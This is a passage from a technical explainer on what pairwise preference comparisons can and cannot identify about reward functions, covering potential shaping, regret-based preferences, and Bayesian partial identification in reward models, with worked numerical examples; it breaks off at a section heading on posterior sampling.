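The same problem arises when people compare items only within groups. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. If each item has its own reward, a different constant can be added to the rewards in each group without changing the predicted choices within any group. For ten items in two unconnected groups, comparisons can determine eight independent reward gaps, instead of the nine they could determine if the groups were connected. Repeated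 comparisons of one poem with one program would supply the ninth. This link may still be weak, since Pukdee and colleagues show that the amount of data needed to fit the rewards depends on how well the comparisons connect the items.

Shared features can also link the groups. If length has the same weight for poems and for code, comparisons within either group help estimate that weight. But this assumes that people feel the same way about length in both, and comparisons within the groups still can't determine any separate constant for "is a program".

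### Inverse temperature and reward scale

The inverse temperature α and the weights θ affect choices only through their product. Doubling α and halving every weight therefore has no effect on any choice probability.

| Inverse temperature | Weights (claims, length) | Log-odds for one more claim and 300 more words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | (10, −5) | −0.5 |

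A careful judge with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless judge with strong ones. Similarly, if annotators may overlook a feature, their choices cannot separate its weight from the attention they give it, because those choices depend on the product of the two.

Modellers usually set α to 1 and let the weights absorb the difference. To estimate α instead, they have to fix the scale of the weights in some other way. The sum-to-one rule in *The Missing Coefficients* does this. Let β = αθ be the product that the choices depend on. Since the entries of θ sum to one, the entries of β sum to α. So

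α = β₁ + β₂ + … + β_L and θ = β/α.

If the weights must sum to one and β, the product of α and the weights, is (3, 1), then α is 4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. This calculation requires knowing all of β, which the comparisons determine only if their feature differences span the feature space. If every feature difference is a multiple of (1, −1), the choices determine only β₁ − β₂. When that difference is 2, β could be (3, 1) or (2, 0), and the second gives α = 2 and weights of 1 and 0. Requiring the weights to sum to one therefore doesn't determine α or the weights in this case.

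The paper estimates the temperature α for a practical reason. It rescales the feature differences so that their weighted sum always lies between −1 and 1. If α were fixed at 1, every choice probability would lie between 27% and 73%, however consistent the user was.

The resulting α still depends on a convention, because it measures how sharply choices follow a weighted average of the features in whatever units the modeller chose. A higher α for one user than for another does not show that the first user cares more about the outcome. The sum-to-one rule is also unsuitable when features can be good or bad, since weights of 1 and −1 sum to zero at any scale.

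### Rewards that add up over time

When the options are a robot's movements or an agent's actions in a game, each option is a sequence of steps with its own reward at every step. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A *trajectory* is a complete run, and a fragment is a stretch of one. The total reward, or *return*, is

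r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest model, people compare trajectories by their returns, with Bradley-Terry noise.

Suppose a robot collects a parcel and then delivers it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Reward A gives 0 for collecting and 20 for delivering, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Reward B gives 9 for collecting and 10 for delivering, so the return is 9 + 0.9 × 10, which is also 18. Comparisons of complete runs therefore cannot show whether collecting the parcel has any value of its own.

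The change has to apply consistently to runs that go differently. Ng, Harada and Russell described the general rule, *potential shaping*, in 1999. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action. States that end the run have a potential of zero. In the example, the state "carrying the parcel" has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0. Entering it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it subtracts 10, whether the robot delivers the parcel or drops it. Waiting there for a step adds 9 − 10 = −1. If the robot waits once before leaving, the changes still cancel: 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

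Over a fragment of n steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

new return = old return + γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

As a run's length goes to infinity, the term for the last state goes to zero, so the return falls by Φ(first state). If every possible starting state has the same potential, all returns change by the same amount, which doesn't affect any comparison of complete runs.

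When runs never end, adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential-based shaping. With a discount of 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds −9 + 10 = 1 to each step. If a run can reach a final state, the potential can't be −10 everywhere, because it has to be zero there. Adding 1 per step then favors longer runs over shorter ones.

### What comparisons of trajectories determine

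In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to the reward function leave each of several kinds of data unchanged. They assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, a known discount factor and inverse temperature, and people who choose exactly as the model describes.

| What people compare | Changes to the reward that never affect the choices |
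|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley-Terry noise | Any change to the rewards of impossible steps |
| Complete runs, with Bradley-Terry noise | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change to steps that no run can reach |
| Fragments, without noise | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change to impossible steps, and in some environments any change that keeps the signs and the order of the step rewards |
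| Complete runs, without noise | At least the changes listed for noisy complete runs, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Lotteries over complete runs, without noise | Exactly the shaping, the unreachable steps and the positive multiplication |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward function almost completely. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The log-odds of choosing the step, divided by α, equal its reward. In the robot example, with α = 1, people would choose the collecting step over the empty fragment half the time under reward A and nearly always under reward B. If α is unknown, the comparisons determine the rewards only up to multiplication by a positive number, because a change in α can offset it.

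It is hard to see how an annotator could make this comparison, which requires judging whether one second of a robot's movement is better or worse than no movement and no time at all. Researchers usually show two clips of equal length, so a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out. The theorem describes what can be learned from comparing every possible pair of fragments, which is more than most datasets provide.

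With noiseless comparisons, which rewards can be told apart can depend on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once gives the same return as taking the worse one twice, so a noiseless comparison of the two is a tie. The tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their common scale undetermined. The theorem on noiseless comparisons of complete runs lists changes to the reward that can never be detected, but there may be others.

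A lottery is a probability distribution over runs. A person might choose between a certain modest result and an even chance of a good one or a bad one. In the theorem, people prefer the lottery with the higher expected return. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such preferences determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards over time, changing the zero point corresponds to the potential shaping in the table, and changing the unit corresponds to the positive multiplication.

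### Why noise reveals the sizes of rewards

In these results, noisy choices give more information than perfect ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, describes an agent that can take a safe action with reward 0 or a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A judge who compares the three outcomes without error ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss in both cases, so no number of these comparisons can show which action is better.

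With Bradley-Terry noise, the frequency of errors depends on the reward gap. At α = 0.1, people choose the prize over safety 75.0% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71.1% if it is worth 9. About 500 comparisons would separate these percentages by two standard errors. At α = 1, people choose safety about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is worth 11 and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. The prize's value is still identifiable in principle, but no realistic dataset would be large enough to distinguish these two values at α = 1.

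The noise must also have the assumed form. If annotators picked the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, they would choose the prize 90% of the time in both cases, and we could infer only the order of the rewards from their choices. Skalse and colleagues also warn that many kinds of noise carry no information about the sizes of rewards.

Language-model preference data rarely repeat a pair, so no one observes these frequencies directly. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the fit then relies on the model's tendency to give similar items similar rewards. In their simulations, a plain Bradley-Terry fit recovered some information about the sizes of reward gaps even when the simulated judges always chose the better item, so that information cannot have come from the judges' errors.

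Suppose a reward is linear in the number of correct claims and the number of words. If someone who never makes a mistake accepts 190 extra words in exchange for one more correct claim but refuses 210, the weight on 100 words must be about −0.5 times the weight on a claim. With enough variety in the feature differences, perfect choices can determine the ratios of all the weights, but not their overall scale.

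### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The simplest model assumes that people compare two clips by the sum of the rewards in each, which Knox and colleagues call the *partial return*. This model ignores where each clip ends. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one two-step clip it moves towards the goal, and in another it moves directly away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people choose each one half the time.

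Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V*(s) is the highest return available from state s and actions have certain results, then

regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state)).

The best available return at the start is −5. The clip that moves towards the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The logistic function of this difference gives a 98% chance that people choose the clip that approaches the goal. When actions have uncertain results, the model uses expected returns, so a good decision has no regret even if it turns out badly.

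Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret are identifiable, by which they mean that, given unlimited choices between all clips of a fixed length, every reward that fits has the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) as the true one. This is a weaker condition than having a unique reward. The proof relies on the fact that clips made up of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. Since only the ranking matters, the result holds with or without noise, and the modeller does not need to know the discount.

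The partial-return model can fail this test in three ways. The first is the gamble, where noiseless choices are not enough to determine whether the prize is worth the risk. The second occurs when runs can end at different times. Adding 2 to every step in the robot's task turns each −1 into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Choices between clips of equal length stay the same, as long as every step in both clips receives the extra 2. Knox and colleagues report that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in their own experiments unless they corrected for this. The third is that the discount cannot be inferred from single-step clips. This applies to most preference data for language models, where a whole response counts as one step, but it is harmless if the language model's task also consists of a single response.

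These failures are consistent with the theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely, because their assumptions differ. Skalse and colleagues include fragments of different lengths, even empty ones, and treat the discount as known, while Knox and colleagues use fragments of equal length and let the discount vary.

In one respect, choices based on regret reveal less about the reward than choices based on partial return. Potential shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it does not change which action is best or by how much. People who judge by regret would therefore make the same choices under rewards A and B for the parcel robot, even between very short clips. Their choices determine the optimal policies but not the reward for each step.

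The result is useful only if people judge by regret. Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 choices from 50 people, who had learned the costs and rewards of a delivery game in dollars. The regret model predicted their choices better than the partial return model did, and the rewards inferred with it led to better policies. Bad moves in the game were easy to recognise and the best route was hard to find, so the participants did not need to be experts. But they all knew the objective and had practised the task, which is often not true of people judging unfamiliar behaviour.

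### When ambiguity is harmless

A developer may not need to know which of two rewards is correct if both lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues use the term *ambiguity tolerance* for cases where every reward that fits unlimited data of a given kind gives the same result in a particular use. The same null direction can therefore be harmless in one use and damaging in another.

Suppose a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Adding a constant to every reward for that prompt doesn't change which response is kept, and neither does multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. But if the developer instead discards every response with a reward below zero, the constant affects how many are kept, and the comparisons contain no information about it.

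Training with reinforcement learning is also sensitive to scale, because its objective is the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a factor τ, for moving away from the original model. Adding a constant for each prompt changes the objective equally for every model, so the best model stays the same. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving τ, so the trained model moves further from the original. Developers who tune τ by trial and error compensate for this without knowing the true scale, but someone who reuses τ with a different reward model may get a very different result.

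When features always change together in the comparisons, the harm from not knowing their separate weights depends on whether they also change together in later options. All three weight vectors in the earlier example give the same predictions for answers in which each extra claim takes 100 words, but for an answer with 300 words of padding, one predicts that people would choose it 18% of the time and another predicts 82%. A language model in training can produce padded answers even if none appeared in the comparisons.

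Potential shaping is harmless for finding the best policy, since it preserves the ranking of actions in every state. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of fragments or complete runs are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people made them. Noiseless comparisons are not always enough when actions have uncertain results, as the gamble shows.

### Using the reward in a different environment

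The conclusion about optimal policies holds only if the environment stays the same. If the probabilities of moving between states change, potential shaping still doesn't affect which policies are optimal, but it can if the discount changes. Suppose the parcel robot can either make its delivery or do another job for an immediate reward of 12. With a discount of 0.9, the delivery is worth 18 under both reward A and reward B, so it is the better choice. With a discount of 0.5, the delivery is worth 10 under A and 14 under B, so the other job is better under A and the delivery is better under B.

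Steps that were impossible during data collection are a more obvious danger, because the comparisons don't constrain their rewards. If a robot later gains access to a new room, its reward there may depend entirely on how the model generalises.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data depend only on expected rewards, even a small change in the probabilities of outcomes can give different expected values to rewards that the data could not distinguish. Suppose a courier takes a bridge and is equally likely to arrive early or late. A reward of 4 for arriving early and 0 for arriving late has an expected value of 2, and so does a reward of −96 for arriving early and 100 for arriving late. Someone who only watches how often the courier takes the bridge cannot distinguish these rewards. If the chance of arriving early rises to 60%, the expected values become 2.4 and −17.6.

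The change can produce any expected value L. The courier's reward could be 5L − 8 for arriving early and 12 − 5L for arriving late, which averages 2 at even odds and exactly L when the chance of arriving early is 60%. The theorem extends this construction to every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. Whatever values we choose for those actions, some reward fits the original data perfectly and gives the actions those values in the new environment.

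The theorem covers data that can be calculated from the expected returns of actions, such as expert demonstrations. It also applies to choices based on regret, because regret depends on the expected result of a decision. The identifiability result for regret therefore gives no guarantee about optimal policies once the transition probabilities change. Noisy comparisons of returns avoid this problem, since a person who compares an early arrival with a late one reveals the difference in reward between the two.

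The construction also needs a reward that depends on the successor state, meaning the state that follows the action. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the courier gets the same reward for taking the bridge whether the arrival is early or late, so no reward can be shifted between those outcomes. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction rules out the theorem's worst cases only by assuming that the true reward depends only on the current state and action. That assumption would be wrong if the courier's customers cared about on-time delivery, unless the model also counted the arrival as a state with its own reward.

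## Reading the width of the posterior

A single number for the posterior's total width combines finite-sample uncertainty with the spread from non-identifiability. Measuring the width one direction at a time separates the two.

### One direction at a time

The Laplace approximation gives the posterior covariance as C = (J + I/σ0²)⁻¹, where

J = α² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ

is the *information matrix*, the precision that the comparisons add to the prior's. An eigenvector of J is a direction v that J stretches without turning, so that Jv = hv, and the number h is its eigenvalue. With d features, J has d perpendicular eigenvectors, which we can scale to length 1. Adding I/σ0² raises every eigenvalue by 1/σ0² and leaves the eigenvectors alone, and inverting the matrix replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal. The posterior variance along v is therefore

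1/(h + 1/σ0²).

The eigenvalue h for direction v is the sum of α² p_i(1 − p_i)(v·Δφ_i)² over the comparisons. In a null direction, every v·Δφ_i is zero, so h is zero and the variance stays at σ0² however many comparisons there are. In other directions, h grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the variance approaches 1/h. With a prior variance of 1, an eigenvalue of 1 halves the variance, and an eigenvalue of 99 reduces it to 0.01.

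A small dataset can miss directions that later pairs would cover, so a zero eigenvalue does not prove that its eigenvector is a null direction.

The data remove a fraction h/(h + 1/σ0²) of the prior variance along v. Adding these fractions over all the eigenvectors gives the *effective number of parameters*, roughly the number of separate combinations of weights that the data determine.

All this assumes a prior with the same variance in every direction. If the weights have different prior variances, the modeller can first multiply each feature by its weight's prior standard deviation, so that each rescaled weight has a prior variance of 1.

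### Two features that always change together

Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers in which the first cites sources and is 100 words longer than the second, which cites none. If we measure length in hundreds of words, every feature difference is (1, 1). Let α be 1 and the prior be N(0, I), and suppose annotators prefer the first answer in 800 of 1,000 comparisons.

The choice probability depends only on the sum of the two weights, s = θ₁ + θ₂, which has a prior variance of 2. The posterior peak solves

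800 − 1000σ(s) − s/2 = 0,

which gives s = 1.38. The eigenvectors of J are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Along (1, 1)/√2, the eigenvalue is 1,000 × 0.160 × 2, or about 321, so the posterior variance is 1/322. The sum is √2 times the coordinate in this direction, so its variance is 2/322, or 0.006, and its standard deviation is 0.08. Along (1, −1)/√2, the eigenvalue is zero. The difference θ₁ − θ₂ keeps its prior variance of 2.

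Each weight is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its variance is (0.006 + 2)/4, or about 0.50. The table shows the effect of adding more comparisons with the same 80% win rate.

| Comparisons | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation of each weight | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.72 | −3.5 |
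| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.71 | −5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 1.41 | 0.71 | −12.7 |

The standard deviation of each weight falls from 1 to 0.72 in the first 100 comparisons, then levels off at 0.707. The correlation between the weights, which is −0.99 after 1,000 comparisons, shows why. If the weight on sources is higher than its estimate, the weight on length must be lower by almost the same amount. The effective number of parameters is 0.997, so a thousand comparisons have determined only one of the two independent combinations of the weights.

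The posterior mean is 0.69 for both the sources weight and the length weight. This equal split comes entirely from the prior, so it isn't evidence that people value sources and length equally. If the prior variance for length were 4 instead of 1, the same choices would give 0.28 for sources and 1.11 for length.

The ambiguity matters when someone uses the reward to choose between a short answer with sources and one without them that is 100 words longer. The reward gap is then θ₁ − θ₂, and its 95% posterior interval runs from −2.8 to 2.8, which corresponds to a 6% to 94% chance that people choose the answer with sources. Ten comparisons between answers like these would reduce this uncertainty more than a million of the original kind. If the ten split evenly, they add an eigenvalue of 10 × 0.25 × 2 = 5 along (1, −1)/√2, and the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 2/6.

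### What the log-determinant measures

The log-determinant of C is the sum of −log(h + 1/σ0²) over all eigenvectors. Null directions contribute the same amount before and after the data, so any change in the log-determinant comes from the other directions. In the example, it falls only because the data narrow the posterior for the sum of the weights.

This is a problem for auditors who use the volume of a posterior to measure ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model and prior to language models. It states that the posterior's volume "directly quantifies" non-identifiability, and treats a falling log-determinant as evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking. The example shows that the volume can shrink without limit while the ambiguity between sources and length does not change.

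Very different posteriors can have the same log-determinant. A posterior with a standard deviation of 0.24 in both directions also has a log-determinant of about −5.8 and would determine both weights fairly well.

The log-determinant can fall even when preferences are inconsistent. No eigenvalue of J is negative, so under the Laplace approximation the posterior is never wider than the prior in any direction, whatever people choose. If the annotators tossed coins and the first answer won 500 of the 1,000 comparisons, the log-determinant would fall to −6.2, which is lower than the −5.8 for 800 wins. It would be lower because an even split gives the most precise estimate of the reward gap, which in this case is close to zero.

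For a Gaussian posterior, half the fall in the log-determinant is the reduction in *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fall of 5.8 corresponds to about 4.2 bits of information about the weights. This is a sensible measure of how much we have learned from the comparisons in total, but it doesn't show which weights remain unknown or whether more comparisons would help.

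### What unlimited data leave to the prior

Econometricians call a model *partially identified* if unlimited data would narrow its parameters to a set of values instead of a single one. In the example, that set is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Lindley remarked in 1971 that non-identifiability causes no real difficulty for Bayesians, because a proper prior always gives a proper posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agreed that the analysis is always possible but added that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. The difference between the weights is one of these quantities.

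The reason is short. Let d = θ₁ − θ₂. The likelihood depends on s alone, so

posterior(s, d) ∝ P(choices | s) × prior(s) × prior(d | s).

The choices change the distribution of s, but the distribution of d given s is the same in the posterior as in the prior. This holds for every prior, not just the Gaussian.

The data can still change the overall distribution of d if d and s are correlated under the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, distinguish this from the distribution of d given s, which the data never change. Suppose again that the prior variance is 1 for sources and 4 for length. People who like the combination are then more likely to like it for its length, and the prior correlation between s and d is −0.6. After the 1,000 comparisons, the mean of d moves from 0 to −0.83, and its variance falls from 5 to 3.2. These changes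 follow from the prior and the value of s, but an analyst could easily mistake them for evidence about why people chose the longer answers with sources. The variance will not fall below 3.2 however many such pairs are added.

A prior with adjustable settings can produce the same effect. If the modeller estimates σ0 from the weights that the comparisons do determine, the estimate also sets the posterior's width along the null directions. Florens and Simoni show that in some models with infinitely many parameters, such as those that use Gaussian processes, the data can identify such a setting even though it does not appear in the likelihood. In reward inference, the posterior would then narrow or widen along the null directions as data arrive, but only because the model assumes that all the weights come from one distribution.

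*Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) shows that, as data grow without limit, the posterior for the identified part of the parameters concentrates on its true value, and the rest follows its prior conditional on that value. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for models whose parameters do not divide neatly into identified and unidentified ones. For the two weights, the limiting posterior is a normal distribution along the line, centred on the equal split.

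Statisticians disagree about whether to report the distribution along the line or just the line. Gustafson tested the distribution's value on a clinical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, so that even unlimited data give only an interval for the average effect. He drew many true values from the prior and found that the posterior's density at the true value was typically about 12% higher than that of a uniform distribution over the interval. This gain depends on the true values coming from the same prior that the analyst uses. The trial data also contained a little information about where in the interval the effect lay, which added about 2.4% to the density. The data in the sources-and-length example contain no such information, because once we know the line, the prior alone determines the distribution along it.

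Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that in large samples a Bayesian credible set leaves out part of the set of values that fit the data, whereas a frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond it. Suppose someone's weights are 3 on sources and −1.62 on length. These weights fit the 800 wins in 1,000 perfectly well, but their difference of 4.62 lies far outside the 95% credible interval of −2.8 to 2.8. A frequentist interval for the difference would be the entire number line.

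One alternative is to put the prior only on what the data can determine. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) places it on the choice probabilities and converts each draw from their posterior into the set of parameters that would produce it. In the example, a uniform prior on the first answer's win rate gives a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.54 for the sum of the weights. The result is a band of lines, and the method doesn't rank the points along each line by plausibility. If no parameters can reproduce the drawn probabilities, the set is empty, which is a sign that the model is wrong. With many different pairs, however, freely drawn probabilities would almost never exactly satisfy the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply. An analyst would have to accept the closest fit, much as the paper proposes for models that fail.

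The band reflects what the choices show more accurately than the posterior does, but it is harder to use. A developer who must pick one answer needs to weight the possibilities, and the posterior provides a weighting. Anyone who uses that weighting should know which parts of it came from the prior.

### Refitting with a wider prior

In a large model, a practical way to find those parts is to fit the posterior twice, the second time with a wider prior. This follows the statistician Andrew Gelman, who suggested in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) calling a parameter weakly identified if it becomes non-identifiable as the scale of the prior goes to infinity. The table shows how much the posterior variance along an eigenvector changes when the prior variance rises from 1 to 4, assuming the eigenvalue stays the same.

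| Eigenvalue h | Variance with prior variance 1 | Variance with prior variance 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.86 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 1.07 |
| 321 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 1.00 |

In the example with sources and length, the standard deviation of the sum stays at 0.08, while that of the difference doubles from 1.41 to 2.83. The standard deviation of each weight also doubles, from 0.71 to 1.41, so the earlier narrowing of the weights was misleading.

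This test also works where comparing the prior with the posterior is misleading. Under the prior with variances of 1 and 4, the variance of the difference fell from 5 to 3.2, which wrongly suggests that the choices were informative about the difference. Multiplying both prior variances by 4 also multiplies the posterior variance by 4, from 3.2 to 12.8.

The posterior variance along a direction can grow with the prior variance even when the direction is not a null direction. For example, when one answer wins ten comparisons out of ten on a single feature, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 raises the posterior variance from 0.42 to 1.15. A modeller can distinguish this case from a null direction by checking the feature differences, because v·Δφ is clearly nonzero when the comparisons are one-sided.

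Gelman wanted a definition that covered both situations, because sparse or one-sided data cause similar problems in practice. Readers of his blog objected that the word already had a precise meaning, which doesn't depend on the prior or the observed outcomes. He agreed to stop using the term in Bayesian work and preferred a graded measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

Some priors cannot be made infinitely wide. Gelman gives the example of a probability with a Beta(2, 2) prior, which has a broad peak between 0 and 1. If the data are uninformative about the probability, the posterior is the same as the prior, so it looks reasonably concentrated even though the data added nothing. The same problem arises with weights that must be positive and sum to one. Instead of widening the prior, a modeller can change its shape, for example by moving its peak, and see which posterior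 estimates move with it.

### Width that affects no ranking

The posterior can stay wide in some directions without causing harm. Suppose three items have separate rewards with independent N(0, 1) priors, and people compare every pair many times. Comparing the first two items gives a feature difference of (1, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), as are the differences for the other pairs, so the average of the three rewards keeps its prior variance of 1/3 no matter how many comparisons people make.

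With unlimited comparisons, each item's reward still has a standard deviation of √(1/3), or 0.58, because all three rewards can shift together without changing the gaps between them. If the estimated rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, their 95% intervals each extend 1.13 in either direction and overlap heavily. The ranking is still certain, because every gap is known exactly. Treating the three errors as independent would give each gap a standard deviation of 0.82 instead of 0. Analysts can avoid this mistake by reporting the uncertainty of the gaps, or by subtracting the average from every reward before calculating the intervals.

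Unless modellers fix the free constant by convention, Liu and colleagues recommend interpreting a learned reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. The spread in the average does not affect these. This approach does not help with sources and length, because the ranking of new answers depends on the unknown difference.

The posterior variance of the reward gap between two options is ΔφᵀCΔφ. After the 1,000 comparisons, the variance is 0.006 for a pair that differs by (1, 1), 0.50 for a pair that differs only in its sources, and 2 for a pair that differs by (1, −1). Averaging ΔφᵀCΔφ over the pairs that will arise in use gives a single number that, unlike the log-determinant, ignores spread in directions along which those pairs don't differ. The average requires a good guess about which pairs will arise.

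### Uncertainty about the next choice

Another way to read the posterior is to ask how well it predicts a new choice, and why the prediction is uncertain. If the probability that A wins is p, the entropy of the choice is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 bits at 80% and zero when the outcome is certain.

Each weight vector in the posterior gives its own value of p. The entropy of their average is the total uncertainty about the choice. The average of their entropies is the aleatoric part, the randomness that would remain if we knew the weights. The rest is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing them:

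H(average p) = average H(p) + epistemic part.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the *mutual information* between the choice and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the parameters reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

People estimate the uncertainty due to disagreement between posterior draws from a handful of models, using a formula that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reviews. Suppose we have only two draws, with weights (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4), and the features of the new pair differ by (1, −1). One draw gives the answer with sources an 80% chance of being preferred, and the other gives it 20%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each draw has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so disagreement between the draws accounts for the remaining 0.28 bits.

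The full posterior after the 1,000 comparisons gives the following values.

| Feature difference of the new pair | Predicted chance | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): sources and 100 more words | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | under 0.001 |
| (1, 0): sources, same length | 65% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| (1, −1): sources and 100 fewer words | 50% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
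| (0, 0): identical features | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two pairs have the same predicted chance for different reasons. When the features are identical, every weight vector gives 50%, so learning the weights would not improve the prediction. For the pair that differs by (1, −1), most weight vectors favour one of the answers, but the posterior is evenly divided over which one.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) applies this decomposition to pairwise preferences to choose which pair to ask about next. Because mutual information is symmetric, the epistemic part equals the expected fall in the entropy of the weights after seeing the choice. Calculating it from the two possible outcomes is much easier than calculating the entropy of a posterior over thousands of weights. The paper derives a closed formula for Thurstone's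 normal version of the model. If we scale the normal curve to match the logistic curve's slope at zero, the formula gives 0.24 bits for the (1, −1) pair, close to the 0.22 from numerical integration of the logistic model.

The decomposition depends on the prior because the posterior does. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 100, with the same comparisons, increases the epistemic part for the (1, −1) pair from 0.22 to about 0.87 bits. The wider prior makes large differences between the weights more plausible, and large differences make choices nearly certain in one direction or the other.

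Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, criticise mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which many people represent by a uniform distribution over the win probability. That distribution yields only 0.28 bits. Someone who is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, and thinks each equally likely, gets the full 1 bit despite having ruled out everything in between. This is odd for a measure of ignorance, but it makes sense as a measure of what one more choice would reveal, because a single choice would tell this person the exact probability and would tell someone with a uniform distribution rather little.

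Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the aleatoric part is an average over the learner's own beliefs, with no clear relation to the true randomness. For the (1, −1) pair, 0.78 bits is not an estimate of how consistent people are. The true randomness is 1 bit if people value sources and length equally, and 0.13 bits if the weights differ by 4.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of the outcome instead of its entropy, partly to avoid such problems. For the (1, −1) pair, the total variance of 0.25 divides into 0.18 aleatoric and 0.07 epistemic, which is broadly similar to the entropy split. The variance split still has the oddity about ignorance, because it gives the uniform distribution 1/12 and the even bet between 0 and 1 a higher value of 1/4.

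A common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data can reduce. Non-identifiability complicates this definition. The 0.22 bits for the (1, −1) pair are epistemic because they come from not knowing the weights, but no number of additional (1, 1) comparisons will reduce them, while comparisons that vary sources and length separately will.

Even those comparisons are informative only if annotators notice the difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the reward gap Δ by an attention factor β, so the log-odds of a choice are βΔ plus a term for default tendencies. People may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because the difference between them is hard to see. If β is 0.1 for the (1, −1) pair, the choice still has 1 bit of entropy, but the information it carries about the weights drops from 0.22 bits to about 0.004.

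When β is also unknown, the choices determine at most the product βΔ, just as they determine at most the product of the inverse temperature and the reward weights. Xing shows that even when β is known, the number of comparisons needed to find the better of two answers is proportional to 1/(β²Δ²), so reducing the attention β to a tenth requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

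## Approximating the posterior in large reward models

The examples so far had one or two weights, so the Laplace approximation took only a few lines of arithmetic. A reward model's final layer has thousands of weights and the network beneath it has billions, so developers need methods that require less computation. Some of these methods preserve the posterior's width along null directions. Others remove it, which makes the posterior look certain about combinations of weights that the comparisons don't determine. We can test a method on the example with sources and length because we know the right answer. After 1,000 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation is 0.08 for the sum of the two weights, 1.41 for their difference, and 0.71 for each weight.

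### Drawing samples from the posterior

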